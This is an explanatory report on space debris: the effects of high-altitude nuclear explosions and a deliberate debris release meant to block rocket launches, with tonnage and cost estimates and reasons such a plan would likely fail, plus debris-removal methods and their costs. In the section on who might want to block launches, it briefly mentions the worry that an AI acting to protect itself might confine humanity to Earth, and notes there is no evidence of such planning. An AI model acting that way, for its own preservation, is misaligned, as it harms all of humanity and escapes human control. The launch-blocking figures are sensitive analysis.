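The Outer Space Treaty's ban on placing nuclear weapons in orbit doesn't cover a warhead on a missile that explodes before it completes an orbit. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 does forbid nuclear explosions in space. Russia is a party to both treaties, but China and North Korea never joined the 1963 treaty.

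A state with a nuclear warhead and a medium-range missile could therefore do much of this damage without a weapon in orbit. In one of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's scenarios, Pakistan fires a nuclear warning shot high over New Delhi. In another, a North Korean warhead explodes on its way up or when an interceptor hits it. The agency thought a state facing defeat might choose such an attack because it would cause great economic damage without killing people directly, which might make nuclear retaliation less likely. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Taking LEO Off the Board* (2026) describes destroying American satellites as part of Russia's plans for nuclear war.

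### Fading radiation and lasting derelicts

The explosion would leave an artificial radiation belt and thousands of derelict satellites. The belt would fade as its electrons leaked into the atmosphere, while the satellites would stay in orbit until air drag brought them down.

The agency calculated how long operators would have to wait to launch replacement satellites after a 20-kiloton explosion 290 km above India. Replacements that could tolerate only 7,000 rads would fail rapidly near 800 km if they launched within a year, but would last almost as long as usual if they launched after 18 to 24 months. Operators could launch replacements that tolerate 65,000 rads to 1,414 km after six months.

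The belt from a one-megaton explosion would start out roughly fifty times as strong as the smaller one. *Radiation-Induced Dark Counts for Silicon Single-Photon Detectors in Space* (2021) gives a lifetime of about 100 days for a belt in low orbit. If the belt weakened by a factor of e (about 2.7) in that time, it would take 13 months to fall to the smaller belt's starting strength, which would extend the wait for ordinary satellites to about three years. The wait could be longer, since some electrons from Starfish Prime lasted for several years.

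Petersen and colleagues calculated how many disabled satellites would remain in low orbit if nobody launched or removed any.

| Time after one megaton | Disabled satellites still in orbit |
|---|---|
| 1 week | About 13,000 |
| 1 year | 5,600 |
| 2 years | 3,200 |
| 10 years | 2,100 |

About 19 collisions are expected in the first year after the explosion, compared with about one without it. A month after the explosion, about 4,400 new fragments over 10 cm would be in orbit. The imagined war would create nearly forty times as many on its first day.

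If the war included a one-megaton explosion, the satellites left near 550 km could not dodge the war's fragments. Up to 17 a year would break up, so at most about 11 would shatter in the eight months before the tumbling Starlinks fell out of orbit. These break-ups and the 19 other collisions would add about 1.3 million fragments over 1 cm to the war's 8.5 million. The 2,100 satellites still in orbit after ten years could matter more in the long run, because most would be at altitudes where derelicts last for decades or centuries.

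### Could rockets still leave?

A large explosion in the wrong place would almost certainly cause a loss of use, because ordinary satellites could not work in much of low orbit for a year or more. Launching replacements early would waste them. Better shielding would help most against small weapons, but RAND found no commercially viable way to protect satellites. Conrad and colleagues describe research into radio transmitters that could push trapped electrons down into the atmosphere. Clearing a radiation belt this way might take several weeks, if it worked at all.

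Cargo could still leave Earth within days of such an attack. The US Space Force's Space Systems Command describes the attack as making space inaccessible to everyone, including the attacker, but that is too strong for rockets that only pass through. Above the equator, the strongest part of the South Atlantic belt would lie between about 2,000 and 3,250 km, and a spacecraft leaving at escape speed would cross it in less than five minutes. Even if the dose rate stayed at its peak for the whole crossing, the spacecraft's electronics would absorb about 8,000 rads, a fifth of what Petersen and colleagues assume an ordinary satellite can take.

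Crews would be in much greater danger, since a few hundred rads to the whole body can kill a person. A capsule's walls stop many electrons, but Conrad and colleagues calculated that a 5-megaton explosion would probably kill astronauts on the space station within two to three hours. In 1962 the Kennedy administration postponed further high-altitude tests until the astronaut Walter Schirra had returned from orbit. An Air Force spokesman later said that radiation left over from Starfish Prime would have killed Schirra if he had flown above 640 km.

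Crews would have to wait, carry more shielding or take a different route. The field lines that hold the South Atlantic belt reach the ground at a magnetic latitude of about 36°, so a rocket that climbed closer to the poles than that would miss most of the belt. For a belt from an explosion farther north, that latitude would be about 47°. Rockets can already fly these routes, but many missions would have to carry less payload.

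One explosion could not close off space permanently, because the radiation belt would fade and the collisions would produce too little debris to block rockets. A state could renew the belt by exploding another weapon every year or two, which might keep ordinary satellites out of low orbit for as long as its warheads lasted and nobody stopped it. Even then, rockets could cross the belt quickly or avoid it near the poles.

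## Assessing a deliberate release of debris to block launches

Neither the imagined war nor a nuclear explosion would leave enough debris to block departing rockets. But someone who wanted to stop launches could carry small pieces of material into orbit and release them, without breaking up any satellites. This would not require a cascade, so only the amount that rockets could lift would limit the amount of debris.

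### Project West Ford

The United States has already deliberately put hundreds of millions of small objects into orbit. In Project West Ford, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory tried to surround the Earth with a belt of fine copper wires, or needles, that would reflect radio signals. The military wanted a backup in case an enemy cut its other long-distance links. The first attempt, in 1961, failed. In May 1963 a second launch released more than 400 million needles, each less than an inch long, which spread into a belt over several weeks, according to Physics Today's *Project West Ford* (1964).

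According to *Space Sustainability*, astronomers objected that such projects were cluttering space. The Space Science Board of the US National Academy of Sciences later concluded that the belt had not interfered with optical or radio astronomy.

The needles orbited at about 3,600 km, where there is almost no drag, but sunlight brought most of them down. Its slight pressure strongly affects thin wires because they have a large area for their mass. Over a few years, the pressure stretched the needles' orbits until their lowest points dipped into the atmosphere.

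Many needles never separated, and some of the clumps are still in orbit. 112.ua's *A Cold War Space Experiment's Enduring Legacy* cites NASA figures that only 120 to 215 million needles spread out in 1963 and that 46 clumps remain, nine of them below 2,000 km. Clumps stay up longer than single needles because they have less area for their mass.

West Ford shows that one launch can release an enormous number of objects, but it is a poor guide to whether debris could block rockets. The needles weighed only about 20 kg in total, and each had about a twenty-fifth of the mass of a 1 mm grain of sand. Sunlight would also take much longer to clear solid grains from that height, because they have less area for their mass. Even the small needle clusters simulated in *Modeling of Copper Needle Clusters from the West Ford Dipole Experiments*, by Wiedemann, Bendisch and colleagues, had area-to-mass ratios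 of 1 to 5 m²/kg, compared with about 0.6 m²/kg for a 1 mm aluminium ball.

### The pellet weapon attributed to Russia

In December 2025 the Associated Press reported that intelligence services in two NATO countries suspected Russia of developing a weapon to attack Starlink satellites by releasing hundreds of thousands of millimetre-sized pellets into their orbits (Leicester, 2025). The news agency saw the findings but could not verify them. The findings included no date for the weapon and no information on whether Russia had tested it. An unnamed official said it was in active development.

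Victoria Samson of Secure World Foundation told the agency, "I don't buy it." She thought the work might be just an experiment by a few scientists. She also pointed out that people sometimes promote such claims to justify more spending on American weapons, though she did not say this had happened here. Brigadier General Christopher Horner, who commands the Canadian military's Space Division, had not been briefed on the weapon but called it "not implausible", given American allegations that Russia is developing a nuclear one.

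Horner feared that such a weapon could disable every Starlink satellite and everything else in similar orbits. The reported number of pellets seems too small for that. If 500,000 pellets spread evenly through a band 50 km deep around an altitude of 550 km, they would hit a recent Starlink satellite about 0.2 times a year. They would hit about one satellite in six if they stayed there for a full year, but only about one in 50 if they fell as quickly as 1 mm aluminium grains, which last about six weeks. Many of the hits would only damage a solar panel. The pellets would hit a departing rocket in about one of every 2.5 million crossings of the band.

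The weapon would also endanger Russia's own satellites and its cosmonauts. The International Space Station and China's Tiangong station both orbit below Starlink, so pellets would sink past them. Samson doubted that Russia would give up so much of its own access to space. Payload's *How to Better Deter Russia in Orbit*, however, summarises an Atlantic Council report which concludes that Russia may be more willing to accept damage to its own satellites for a strategic gain.

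Later sources have not confirmed the weapon. The summary of Secure World Foundation's 2026 survey does not list it among the year's main developments. In May 2026 the Foreign Policy Research Institute reviewed articles about Starlink in a journal linked to Russia's defence ministry. The proposals in those articles include blinding satellites with lasers, sending jamming satellites into the same orbits and destroying satellites with precision weapons. One proposal involves clouds of material, but they would float in the air 5 to 8 km up and block signals to ground terminals.

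Russia's hostility towards satellites that help Ukraine is better documented. Meduza's *Russia is escalating its confrontation with the West in orbit* (2026) reports that on 18 October a Russian inspection satellite came closer than ever before to one operated by ICEYE, which supplies Ukraine with radar images.

The Outer Space Treaty bans "weapons of mass destruction" from orbit but does not define them, so it is unclear whether a pellet weapon would be legal. The Lieber Institute's *Beyond Nuclear* (2026) argues that the ban should cover pellets, because they could disable satellites across a region as indiscriminately as a nuclear explosion. A UN definition from 1948 supports this reading, since it includes future weapons with destructive effects comparable to those of an atomic bomb. But a state could reply that the comparison was meant for weapons that kill large numbers of people.

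The ban would not cover a pellet weapon carried on a missile that never entered orbit, just as it does not cover a nuclear warhead carried that way. This gap matters little for blocking launches, because pellets that never reached orbital speed would soon fall back to Earth.

### The plan to leave first and close the way behind

Forethought's research note describes a much larger release. In this scenario, someone first sends self-sustaining machines to the Moon or beyond that can build industry and eventually do anything that people on Earth could. Their allies on Earth, or the machines themselves, then fill low orbit with small grains so that nobody can follow. By the time launches are possible again, the first settlers are strong enough to keep everyone else out indefinitely.

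The debris would only have to last until then. Forethought thinks this is more worrying than an accidental cascade, because someone who releases debris on purpose can choose its size and is not limited to the mass already in orbit.

### How much debris it would take

For grains about 1 mm across, the earlier formula for the average number of hits on a departing rocket becomes:

E = (M/m) × σ × D / V

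M is the total mass of the grains, m is the mass of one grain (about a milligram), and V is the volume they fill, about 600 billion cubic kilometres. σ is the rocket's cross-section, again 100 m². D is the distance the rocket travels relative to the grains, which Forethought sets at 1,000 km, the depth of the region. This gives 0.00017 hits per tonne released.

By that formula, an average of 100 hits per launch would take about 590,000 tonnes of debris, and 10 hits would take 59,000. Forethought's figures are about a tenth of these, at 58,000 and 6,000 tonnes, apparently because of a slip in converting kilograms to tonnes.

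Another mistake, which partly cancels out the first, makes the task look harder than it is. The grains move too, so D should be the relative speed multiplied by the crossing time. At 10 km/s for 500 seconds, D is 5,000 km, which reduces the mass needed to a fifth.

| Average hits per launch | Chance of avoiding every hit | Forethought's figure | By Forethought's formula | Using relative speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
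| 1 | 37% | Not given | 5,900 tonnes | 1,200 tonnes |
| 10 | 1 in 22,000 | 6,000 tonnes | 59,000 tonnes | 12,000 tonnes |
| 100 | Practically none | 58,000 tonnes | 590,000 tonnes | 118,000 tonnes |

If every hit destroyed the rocket, an average of 10 hits per launch would be enough to stop almost all departures. Other countries would need about 15,000 launches for an even chance of getting one rocket through. A larger rocket would be hit more often, so less debris would be needed. For a Starship seen from the side, the masses in the last column would fall by a further factor of 4.5.

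At the 2025 rate of about 3,700 tonnes a year, all the world's rockets would need about three years to lift 12,000 tonnes and 32 years to lift 118,000. But if the mass launched each year kept growing by 30% a year, it would reach 12,000 tonnes by about 2030.

Several governments could afford the plan even at today's launch prices. Forethought assumes a current price of about $1,000 per kilogram, at which launching 12,000 tonnes would cost about $12 billion. It expects prices to fall to about 2% of that level in 15 years, which would reduce the cost to about $240 million. This forecast is very uncertain because it assumes that the number of launches will keep growing and that prices will keep falling as they have for SpaceX.

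The release would contain about 11 trillion grains, roughly 26,000 times the number of fragments over 1 mm that the imagined war would produce. No plausible cascade would produce so many small pieces at once.

### Why the closure would probably fail

The mass estimate assumes that every hit is fatal, but an ordinary tank wall might stop many 1 mm grains. Larger pieces would do more damage, but a piece ten times as wide has a thousand times the mass. If departing rockets had shields that stopped everything up to 1 cm, an attacker would need about 12 million tonnes of larger pieces to cause 10 dangerous hits per launch. Launching that much mass at the 2025 rate would take over 3,000 years.

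Shields also improve a rocket's chances much faster than repeated launches do. A shield that stopped 99% of dangerous hits would reduce an average of 100 per rocket to one, and more than a third of rockets would get through. Forethought therefore thinks that escaping rockets would probably have the advantage eventually. It also expects that a real attempt to block launches would take 10 to 1,000 times as much mass as its formula gives, even without better protection. However, fitting the shields would take time, and blocking launches for a few years might be enough for the plan to succeed.

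Drag would also pull the grains down. If they started out evenly spread between 250 and 1,250 km, about half would be gone within two years, and keeping up an average of 10 hits would mean replacing about 6,000 tonnes in that time. The upper part of the cloud would clear much more slowly, because grains there last for a decade or more. Drag alone would therefore not make the plan fail, but it would make a long closure much more expensive.

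Replacing the grains would mean sending more rockets into the cloud, where they would be as exposed to impacts as any other rockets. If the releasing side had shields good enough to protect its rockets, other countries could build similar shields and leave Earth.

The side that released the debris would also lose all its own satellites in low orbit. In a cloud dense enough to hit each departing rocket 10 times, a 10 m² satellite would be hit about every eight minutes. All working satellites there would probably fail within days, including those the releasing side used to watch for an attack.

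An operation of this size would be obvious long before it was complete. Lifting 12,000 tonnes would take 80 Starship flights at 150 tonnes each, about a quarter as many launches as the world made in 2025. Satellites would begin to fail after the first few releases, while rockets could still leave Earth. Other states could use that time to attack the launch sites, which are hard to hide and easy to damage. They could also send their own machines after the first settlers. These machines would only need to delay the settlers long enough for others to catch up, not found a lasting settlement themselves.

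Forethought also doubts that the plan makes sense, because a side strong enough to defeat everyone who tried to stop it could take over the Earth directly, without the debris. But a nuclear power might be able to deter attacks on its launch sites for some months without being able to take over the Earth. The plan would be most dangerous in the hands of such a state, provided that it already had a self-sustaining settlement in space, which nobody is close to having.

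### Releasing debris from the Moon

A settlement on the Moon, out of reach of most weapons on Earth, could try to release the debris using Moon rock. Because the Moon's gravity is weak, escaping it takes about 2.8 megajoules per kilogram, compared with about 32 to reach low Earth orbit from the ground. The advantage is greater in practice, because a rocket leaving Earth also has to push through air and carry extra fuel to lift its own fuel.

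The hard part of putting lunar rock into low Earth orbit is slowing it down. Rock thrown from the Moon towards the Earth speeds up as it falls, passes the Earth at about 11 km/s and climbs back out to about the Moon's distance. To stay in low orbit, it would have to lose about 3 km/s on arrival.

Repeated passes through the atmosphere could provide the braking. Forethought estimates that each of the first orbits would take about 10 days and that 10 to 20 passes would be necessary, which would give the rest of the world three to six months to react. This method requires small corrections between passes, which loose grains could not make. Air would slow each grain differently, and nearly all of them would burn up or stay on elongated orbits.

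The settlers would therefore need spacecraft with engines to carry the rock into low orbit. The number of spacecraft would limit how much they could release, just as the number of rockets limits a release from Earth. Launching from the Moon would mainly make the operation harder for other countries to stop. Such an operation would require a large lunar industry, and an actor that far ahead might not need to block anyone else's launches.

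Forethought also considers a debris cloud at L1, a point where the gravity of two bodies balances. Outbound spacecraft often pass this point, but debris would drift away because the balance is unstable, and rockets could take other routes.

### Who might want to do it

Someone who tried to close off space completely would most plausibly want exclusive access to it. The value of that access depends on how much the first settlers could keep for themselves in the long run. Other motives would require much less debris or would make little sense.

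Using debris for blackmail is more plausible than using it to block launches, because a state could threaten everyone's satellites without being able to stop rockets. At a hundredth of the debris density needed for 10 hits per launch, a 10 m² satellite would still take one or two hits a day. Clayton Swope of CSIS, a Washington think tank, told Leicester that the reported Russian system "feels like a weapon of fear". A state that depended little on satellites could make the threat more credibly than one that would lose thousands of its own. Forethought is unsure why a rogue state would choose debris over other ways of causing worldwide damage.

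Debris would probably be a poor defence against a nuclear attack by long-range missiles. These missiles spend most of their flight at the height of low orbit, but their warheads are much smaller than rockets. The cloud that hits each departing rocket 10 times would hit a warhead with a cross-section of 1 m² about 0.2 times on average in 20 minutes, and the warhead's heat shield might survive a hit. The enemy could also use weapons that stay in the atmosphere. By releasing the debris, the defender would also disable its own surveillance satellites and give other states a strong reason to act against it.

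Some people worry that a group, or an AI acting to protect itself, might want to confine humanity to the Earth. In *Kessler Syndrome*, an article for a New Zealand sceptics' society, Borthwick (2026) lists these ideas among conspiracy theories about debris and replies that a deliberate cascade would hurt everyone, including whoever caused it. That gives most governments a good reason not to cause one, but it would not deter someone who cared more about keeping people on Earth than about satellites.

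There is no evidence that any group or AI is planning to release debris to block launches. Either would have to control a large part of the world's launch industry for months while everyone else tried to take it back. Anyone with that much control could probably stop the launches without releasing debris.

Forethought also describes a scenario in which the world agrees to confine itself to Earth for a time because nobody could check what others were sending into deep space. It considers this possible but very implausible. A world able to reach and enforce such an agreement could close its launch sites instead of releasing debris that would endanger its satellites.

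### Simpler ways to stop launches

Rockets are easiest to stop before they reach orbit. An attacker could sabotage launch sites, shoot down rockets in flight or attack them from space. Forethought's *Could Space Debris Block Access to Outer Space?*, a shorter version of the research note, points out that armed forces very likely already study how to stop missiles as they climb. The orbital interceptors planned for missile defence might be able to hit civilian rockets too.

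Interceptors and sabotage would let an attacker choose whose rockets to stop, while keeping its own satellites and its own ability to leave Earth. A debris cloud would threaten everyone's rockets, including the attacker's. But to use interceptors or sabotage, the attacker would have to keep watching every launch site and be willing to fight whoever used one. Debris would keep blocking launches even after the attacker had lost a war, which could make it attractive to someone who expected to lose.

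In an online discussion of *Could Space Debris Block Access to Outer Space?*, its author called deliberate debris "much less of a big deal" than it had seemed before the research, and thought there could be much better ways to block launches. Forethought did not analyse those methods, so the weakness of debris as a barrier does not show that launches are unlikely to be blocked by other means.

### What payload inspection could catch

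Launch companies already check most of what they carry, mainly because a faulty payload could damage the rocket. Satellite makers and insurers also want to know that a spacecraft will work. Anyone planning a large debris release would therefore probably need to be a state or a major launch company, or have help from one.

Forethought suggests an international agreement under which inspectors would check payloads before launch, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency checks nuclear material. Inspectors would easily recognise a release large enough to threaten departures, since it would involve thousands of tonnes of material with no ordinary use in orbit. Finding one such payload might be enough to raise the alarm. A lunar settlement could accept similar checks on its launches.

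Inspection would work less well against a small weapon like the one attributed to Russia. Forethought thinks it would currently be too easy to hide a destructive device in an ordinary payload, and a state that launches its own military satellites could refuse inspection.

After an attack, the pellets might be too small for routine tracking, but Swope expected people to work out what had happened once satellites began to fail. Launch records could then help identify who was responsible, though less reliably than an inspection beforehand.

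## Assessing whether the debris could be removed

Any closure of space would last only until people cleared the debris or drag brought it down. Clean-up includes both removing large derelicts before they break up and clearing the fragments afterwards. A visiting spacecraft can remove derelicts one at a time, but the fragments are far too numerous for that.

### Catching a tumbling satellite

Dead satellites are hard to remove because they can't keep themselves steady and most have nothing for another craft to grip. Engineers plan to deal with these problems on ClearSpace-1, a European mission. According to ESA's *ADRIOS ClearSpace-1* (2026), a set of slides from the mission team, the mission will send a 600 kg craft to remove PROBA-1, a 95 kg satellite that orbits at altitudes between 542 and 657 km.

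The craft will spend about three months matching PROBA-1's orbit. At long range, the satellite will appear in its camera only as a dot, which gives a direction but no distance. Closer in, a ranging device will measure the distance. Once the satellite looks large enough in the pictures, software will work out which way it is facing and how it is turning. The craft will then close in and circle the satellite for about five weeks, on paths that would keep it from drifting into the satellite if its engines failed. After that, it will manoeuvre at close range for another three weeks.

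To capture the satellite, the craft matches its tumble, so that the satellite appears still from the craft. Four arms close around it gently enough to avoid breaking anything. The craft then stops the tumble and takes three days to lower the lowest point of their orbit. Atmospheric drag should bring both down within five years.

Large derelicts are harder to remove because parts of them can survive re-entry, so a tug has to aim them at empty ocean, which takes a strong engine burn. The cheapest design in the NASA study *Cost and Benefit Analysis of Orbital Debris Remediation* (Colvin, Karcz and Wusk, 2023) is a reusable tug that pushes the derelict onto a path that meets the Earth's surface, lets go, climbs back up and refuels in orbit. The study also cites Japanese research on using a 50-watt laser from 200 m away to stop an object from tumbling. If the object turned once a minute, this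 would take about ten hours for one weighing 150 kg and three months for one weighing 8.2 tonnes.

### What has flown and what is planned

No craft is known to have captured an uncooperative derelict in low orbit and brought it down. Gopalan and Honnappa made a broader claim in November 2026, writing that nobody had yet removed a piece of debris from orbit, which is wrong if taken literally. In 1984 space shuttle astronauts brought home two communications satellites, Palapa B2 and Westar 6, that faulty motors had left in useless orbits, but ground controllers could still steer both. In 2022 a Chinese craft towed a dead navigation satellite out of the geostationary ring, but only to a higher graveyard orbit.

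The closest attempt so far was by the Japanese company Astroscale, whose ADRAS-J craft inspected a spent Japanese rocket stage at close range in 2024. The craft's successor is due to capture the same stage. Aviation Week's *Astroscale Selects Isar Aerospace To Launch Japanese Debris Mission* reports that a German start-up will launch that mission. Two further tests are due before the end of the decade. The Swiss start-up ClearSpace is preparing one, called PRELUDE, with ESA (ClearSpace, 2026). sorae's *アストロスケール仏法人、OneWeb衛星の軌道離脱実証に参画* (2026) describes the other, which involves docking with a OneWeb internet satellite.

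| Mission | Task | Date |
|---|---|---|
| ADRAS-J | Inspect a spent rocket stage | Flown in 2024 |
| ADRAS-J2 | Capture the same stage and bring it down | Launch in Japan's 2027 fiscal year |
| PRELUDE | Test technology for removing and servicing satellites | Launch in 2027 |
| ELSA-M | Capture satellites that carry magnetic docking plates | Launch in Astroscale's 2028 fiscal year |
| OneWeb demonstration | Dock with a satellite and lower its orbit | 2029 to 2030 |
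| ClearSpace-1 | Capture PROBA-1 and bring it down | Launch in 2030, re-entry in 2034 |

The ClearSpace-1 team calls its mission the first removal of an unprepared object, but ADRAS-J2 would remove one earlier if both missions keep to schedule. ClearSpace-1's launch has already slipped five years, from 2025 to 2030. ESA first hired ClearSpace in 2020 to remove part of a Vega rocket. In August 2023 another piece of debris hit that target and knocked fragments off it, so ESA chose PROBA-1 instead. On 17 November 2026 ESA signed a contract worth over €102 million with the German company OHB to build the craft, according to sorae's *宇宙ゴミ除去ミッション「ClearSpace-1」製造段階へ ESAとOHBが契約、打ち上げは2030年予定* (2026).

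That is about $112 million, using the conversion in Aviation Week's *OHB To Lead ESA Space Debris Removal Mission*, or $1.2 million per kilogram of PROBA-1. Gopalan and Honnappa also put the cost of the other missions at around $100 million each. Later missions should cost much less per kilogram, because the cost of these first missions includes developing the technology, and they target few or small objects.

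### Which derelicts, and how many a year

In 2021 Darren McKnight and colleagues published a list of the 50 most worrying derelicts in low orbit. These objects, mostly old Soviet or Russian hardware, weigh about 260 tonnes in total and orbit at altitudes between 600 and 1,100 km. *Cost and Benefit Analysis of Mitigating, Tracking, and Remediating Orbital Debris* (Locke, Colvin and colleagues, 2024), NASA's follow-up study, estimates that bringing such objects down under control would cost $4,000 to $60,000 per kilogram. At those rates, removing all 50 would cost about $1 billion to $16 billion.

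The benefit is just as uncertain. Locke and colleagues estimated that removing one object from the list would save satellite operators an average of $22 million to $200 million over 30 years, almost all of it by preventing new debris. The savings could therefore be anywhere from a tenth of the cost to ten times the cost. Much of this range comes from differences between NASA's and ESA's debris models, especially in their estimates of how many tiny pieces flake off old surfaces.

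Colvin and colleagues estimate that each year there is about a 3% chance that at least one of the 50 objects will collide with other debris, so removing them all would prevent roughly one collision every 30 years. That is a modest benefit within one lifetime, but it would keep growing because many of these objects will stay in orbit for centuries. Locke and colleagues expect their most optimistic estimate of the net benefit to triple if they count 50 years instead of 30.

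In a widely cited NASA simulation from around 2010, removing about five large objects a year held the debris population in low orbit roughly steady for two centuries. Removing five objects of the average weight on McKnight's list would cost between $100 million and $1.6 billion a year. But NASA assumed that launches would continue at the rate of the 2000s and that operators would dispose of 90% of their new hardware properly, and neither assumption fits the present. If 30% of rocket stages failed to leave orbit, as ESA assumed in its forecasts, the roughly 300 launches of 2025 could have left up to 90 new derelict stages, though many would be in orbits low enough to decay soon.

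Preventing debris is much cheaper than removing it. Locke and colleagues estimate that the extra fuel needed to bring a medium-sized satellite down from 800 km straight after its mission costs $85,000 to $425,000. At their rates for an uncontrolled re-entry, using a tug to remove a 600 kg satellite later would cost $1.8 million to $24 million.

### Nudging derelicts out of the way

Another approach is to leave derelicts in orbit and push one aside when a collision looks likely. A laser on the ground or in space would first measure the paths of two approaching derelicts to within a few metres or tens of metres, which would show most alarms to be false. If a collision still looked likely, the laser would heat the surface of one derelict until a thin layer boiled off, changing its speed by 1 to 10 centimetres per second. A change of even 1 cm/s along the direction of flight shifts an object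 by about 2.6 km after a day.

Locke and colleagues estimate that a system able to nudge every intact derelict in low orbit would cost $360 million to $1.1 billion to build and $15 million to $50 million a year to run. It would prevent about one collision every seven years. In the best case, its benefits would be 300 times its costs, the highest ratio for any clean-up method they studied. In the worst case, it would not recover its cost within 30 years. The derelicts could still explode, and the risk of collision would return if anyone switched the system off.

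### Clearing small fragments

Fragments between 1 and 10 cm are too numerous to visit one by one and mostly too small to track routinely, but a laser could remove them without a permanent record of their orbits. A radar or telescope would watch a patch of sky until a fragment appeared, then follow it just long enough to aim the laser. The operators would check that no aircraft or satellite was in the way. The laser would then fire very short pulses, each boiling a few nanometres off the surface. The vapour would push the fragment the other way, slowing it until its orbit dipped into the atmosphere.

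Estimates of the cost of removing debris with a laser on the ground range from $300 to $6,000 per fragment. The upper figure comes from Project Orion, a 1996 American design that would remove 30,000 fragments in three years. Colvin and colleagues assumed that a more powerful later version would remove 150,000 in the same time. A laser in space avoids blurring by the air and can push fragments from better angles. Colvin and colleagues estimated that it would cost $300 per fragment if all the debris were aluminium and $3,000 if it were all made of material that responds poorly to lasers, such as carbon composite. Nobody has yet removed debris with a laser, and the NASA analysts warn that their figures probably understate development costs.

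Removing smaller pieces requires physical contact. A sweeper is a large sheet or pad that catches or slows whatever hits it, but it would hit little because debris is spread so thinly. Just after the imagined war, a sheet 100 m on each side at an altitude of 850 km would each year meet about 50 of the 2.1 million fragments larger than 1 cm and about 3,000 of the 110 million larger than 1 mm. Locke and colleagues found that, to pay for itself, a sweeper would have to catch about 40 times as much valuable debris as they calculated it would.

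The other proposal is to release 20 to 40 tonnes of fine tungsten dust at 1,100 km. The dust would hit small debris, slow it and sink with it, clearing more debris at lower altitudes on the way. This would cost $408 million to $816 million and might remove 1.2 billion pieces between 1 and 3 mm, at 34 to 68 cents each. The study's table gives a figure a thousand times higher, apparently by mistake. The dust grains are about as harmful as the natural micrometeoroids that satellites already withstand, but the idea is speculative, and an error would affect every satellite below 1,100 km.

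Drag devices suit large objects better. A sail of about 230 m² would bring a typical 3-tonne derelict down from 850 km in 25 years instead of 220. But a spacecraft would first have to reach the derelict and attach the sail, and Colvin and colleagues found that using a reusable tug instead might be cheaper.

### The worked case

Tugs could remove the 20 derelicts at 850 km before the war for $240 million to $3.6 billion, or $110 to $1,700 for each fragment over 1 cm that the war would otherwise make from them. That is cheaper than most estimates for lasers. But nobody would know in advance which derelicts to remove. If a derelict had the same chance of an accidental collision as an object on McKnight's list, about 0.06% a year, then over 30 years removing it would prevent on average less than 2% as many fragments as removing one that the war would break up. The cost per fragment would then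 be $6,000 to $95,000.

After the war, the best course for much of the debris would be to wait.

| Debris | Number a year after the war | Cost of removal | If nobody removed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1 mm, all altitudes | 110 million | No proven method | 23 million left after 10 years |
| Over 1 cm, from 550 km | 830,000 | $250 million to $5 billion | 15,000 left after 10 years |
| Over 1 cm, from 850 km | 2 million | $600 million to $12 billion | 970,000 left after 10 years, 140,000 after 50 |
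| Heavy enough to shatter a derelict, from 850 km | 2,200 | See below | About 2,000 left after 50 years |

The fragments from 550 km would mostly fall before anyone could build a laser to remove them. Lasers would be more useful against the fragments from 850 km. About half of those would fall within a decade anyway, so clearing them all in that time would mean removing between one and two million. This would take two to four stations at the rate that Colvin and colleagues assume for the improved ground laser, or 10 to 20 at the original Project Orion rate.

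The 2,200 heavy fragments, each weighing at least 2.4 kg, matter most for a cascade because they would shatter another derelict about every 14 years. Sending a $100 million mission to each would cost $220 billion. A cheaper option is a small satellite carrying a 100-watt laser that follows one object at a time. Japanese researchers estimated that it could lower a 150 kg object from 1,200 km to 500 km in about a year. By simple proportion, a 2.4 kg fragment at 850 km would need about three days, so one satellite would have to fire for at least 18 years to lower all 2,200, and nine satellites for at least two years. This leaves out fuel and the time spent travelling between fragments, which could easily exceed the firing time.

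Nudging might be cheaper still. A solid aluminium ball of 2.4 kg is 12 cm across, so most of these fragments would be large enough to track. At NASA's prices, a nudging system would cost $1.1 billion to $3.6 billion over 50 years. But the system would have to be larger than the one NASA priced, because the war would add 42,000 trackable pieces near 850 km and many more close approaches to check.

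Clean-up craft could survive among this debris. A 10 m² tug near 850 km altitude would be hit by a fragment over 1 cm about once every 20 years on average.

### Consent, money and weapons

Under the Outer Space Treaty, a state keeps jurisdiction over the objects on its register, even dead ones, and there is no law of salvage in space, so anyone removing debris needs the owner's permission. The planned missions have chosen targets whose owners support them: a Japanese stage, an ESA satellite and a OneWeb satellite whose operator is a partner. But a Western or Japanese tug would need Russia's consent to remove most of the objects on McKnight's list.

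Fragments are a further difficulty because nobody could trace two million of them to their owners. According to *Policy remains critical to incentivizing space debris removal efforts*, a blog post by the law firm Maynard Nexsen, space law barely defines debris. States would probably have to agree in advance that anyone may remove unidentified pieces below a certain size.

Paying for the work is also difficult. *Space Sustainability* explains that whoever pays for a cleaner orbit bears the whole cost, while competitors share the benefit. Uncertain costs have made companies hesitant, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How do you clean up 170 million pieces of space junk?*. Governments are the obvious customers for removing large derelicts, since Locke and colleagues found that about 95% of the risk from the 50 objects falls on military spacecraft and civil ones in routine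 service, such as weather satellites.

A craft that can grab a dead satellite can also grab a working one. The ClearSpace-1 slides advertise the technology's "high relevance for dual-use applications", meaning military as well as civilian. In October 2026 Astroscale won a £15 million British defence contract (Faleti, 2026, *Astroscale Wins £15 Million UK Contract alongside New Space Security Agreement*). The same month, it proposed a fleet of craft to guard satellites against attack (Pultarova, 2026, *Astroscale proposes fleet of 'bodyguard' spacecraft to protect satellites from orbital attacks*). Military customers could help pay for removal technology, but their involvement gives rivals more reason to fear a tug that comes near their satellites. Advance notice of each approach and open tracking data would help reduce that fear, since a tug takes weeks to close in.

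Lasers for moving debris make poor weapons, according to Colvin and colleagues. They deliver tens of kilojoules per pulse, but destroying a satellite with a pulsed laser would take about 100 megajoules. They could damage a satellite's camera, but so can the 40-watt lasers that observatories already use. However, a laser that can push a derelict out of a satellite's path could also push one into it, though the satellite could usually dodge if its operator was tracking the derelict.

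### Could AI-driven industry outpace a cascade?

Forethought considers what would happen after an "industrial explosion", in which AI and robots multiply the world's output very quickly. It hopes clean-up would become much cheaper, as green energy did, and mentions early designs that use nets and lightweight foams. But it thinks a cascade would be more likely than not within about ten years of such an explosion if clean-up and collision avoidance did not improve much and operators kept breaking disposal rules. The amount of debris might then grow too fast to stop until it levelled off by itself.

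There are good reasons to expect removal costs to fall. Cheap launches would cut the price of tugs and their fuel, and better software could let one team run hundreds of captures at once. Cheap manufacturing would lower the cost of ground lasers, which also would not have to enter the debris. If everything in low Earth orbit shattered, removing the 475 million fragments over 1 cm would cost between $140 billion and $2.9 trillion at today's estimates. Clearing them in ten years would take about 950 of the improved ground lasers. A cleanup of this size is far beyond any current space programme, but a much larger economy could afford it.

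The comparison with green energy is weaker than it looks, because solar panels became cheap while millions of customers were buying them. Debris removal has hardly any customers, and AI would not by itself give anyone a reason to pay for it or give Russia a reason to consent to it.

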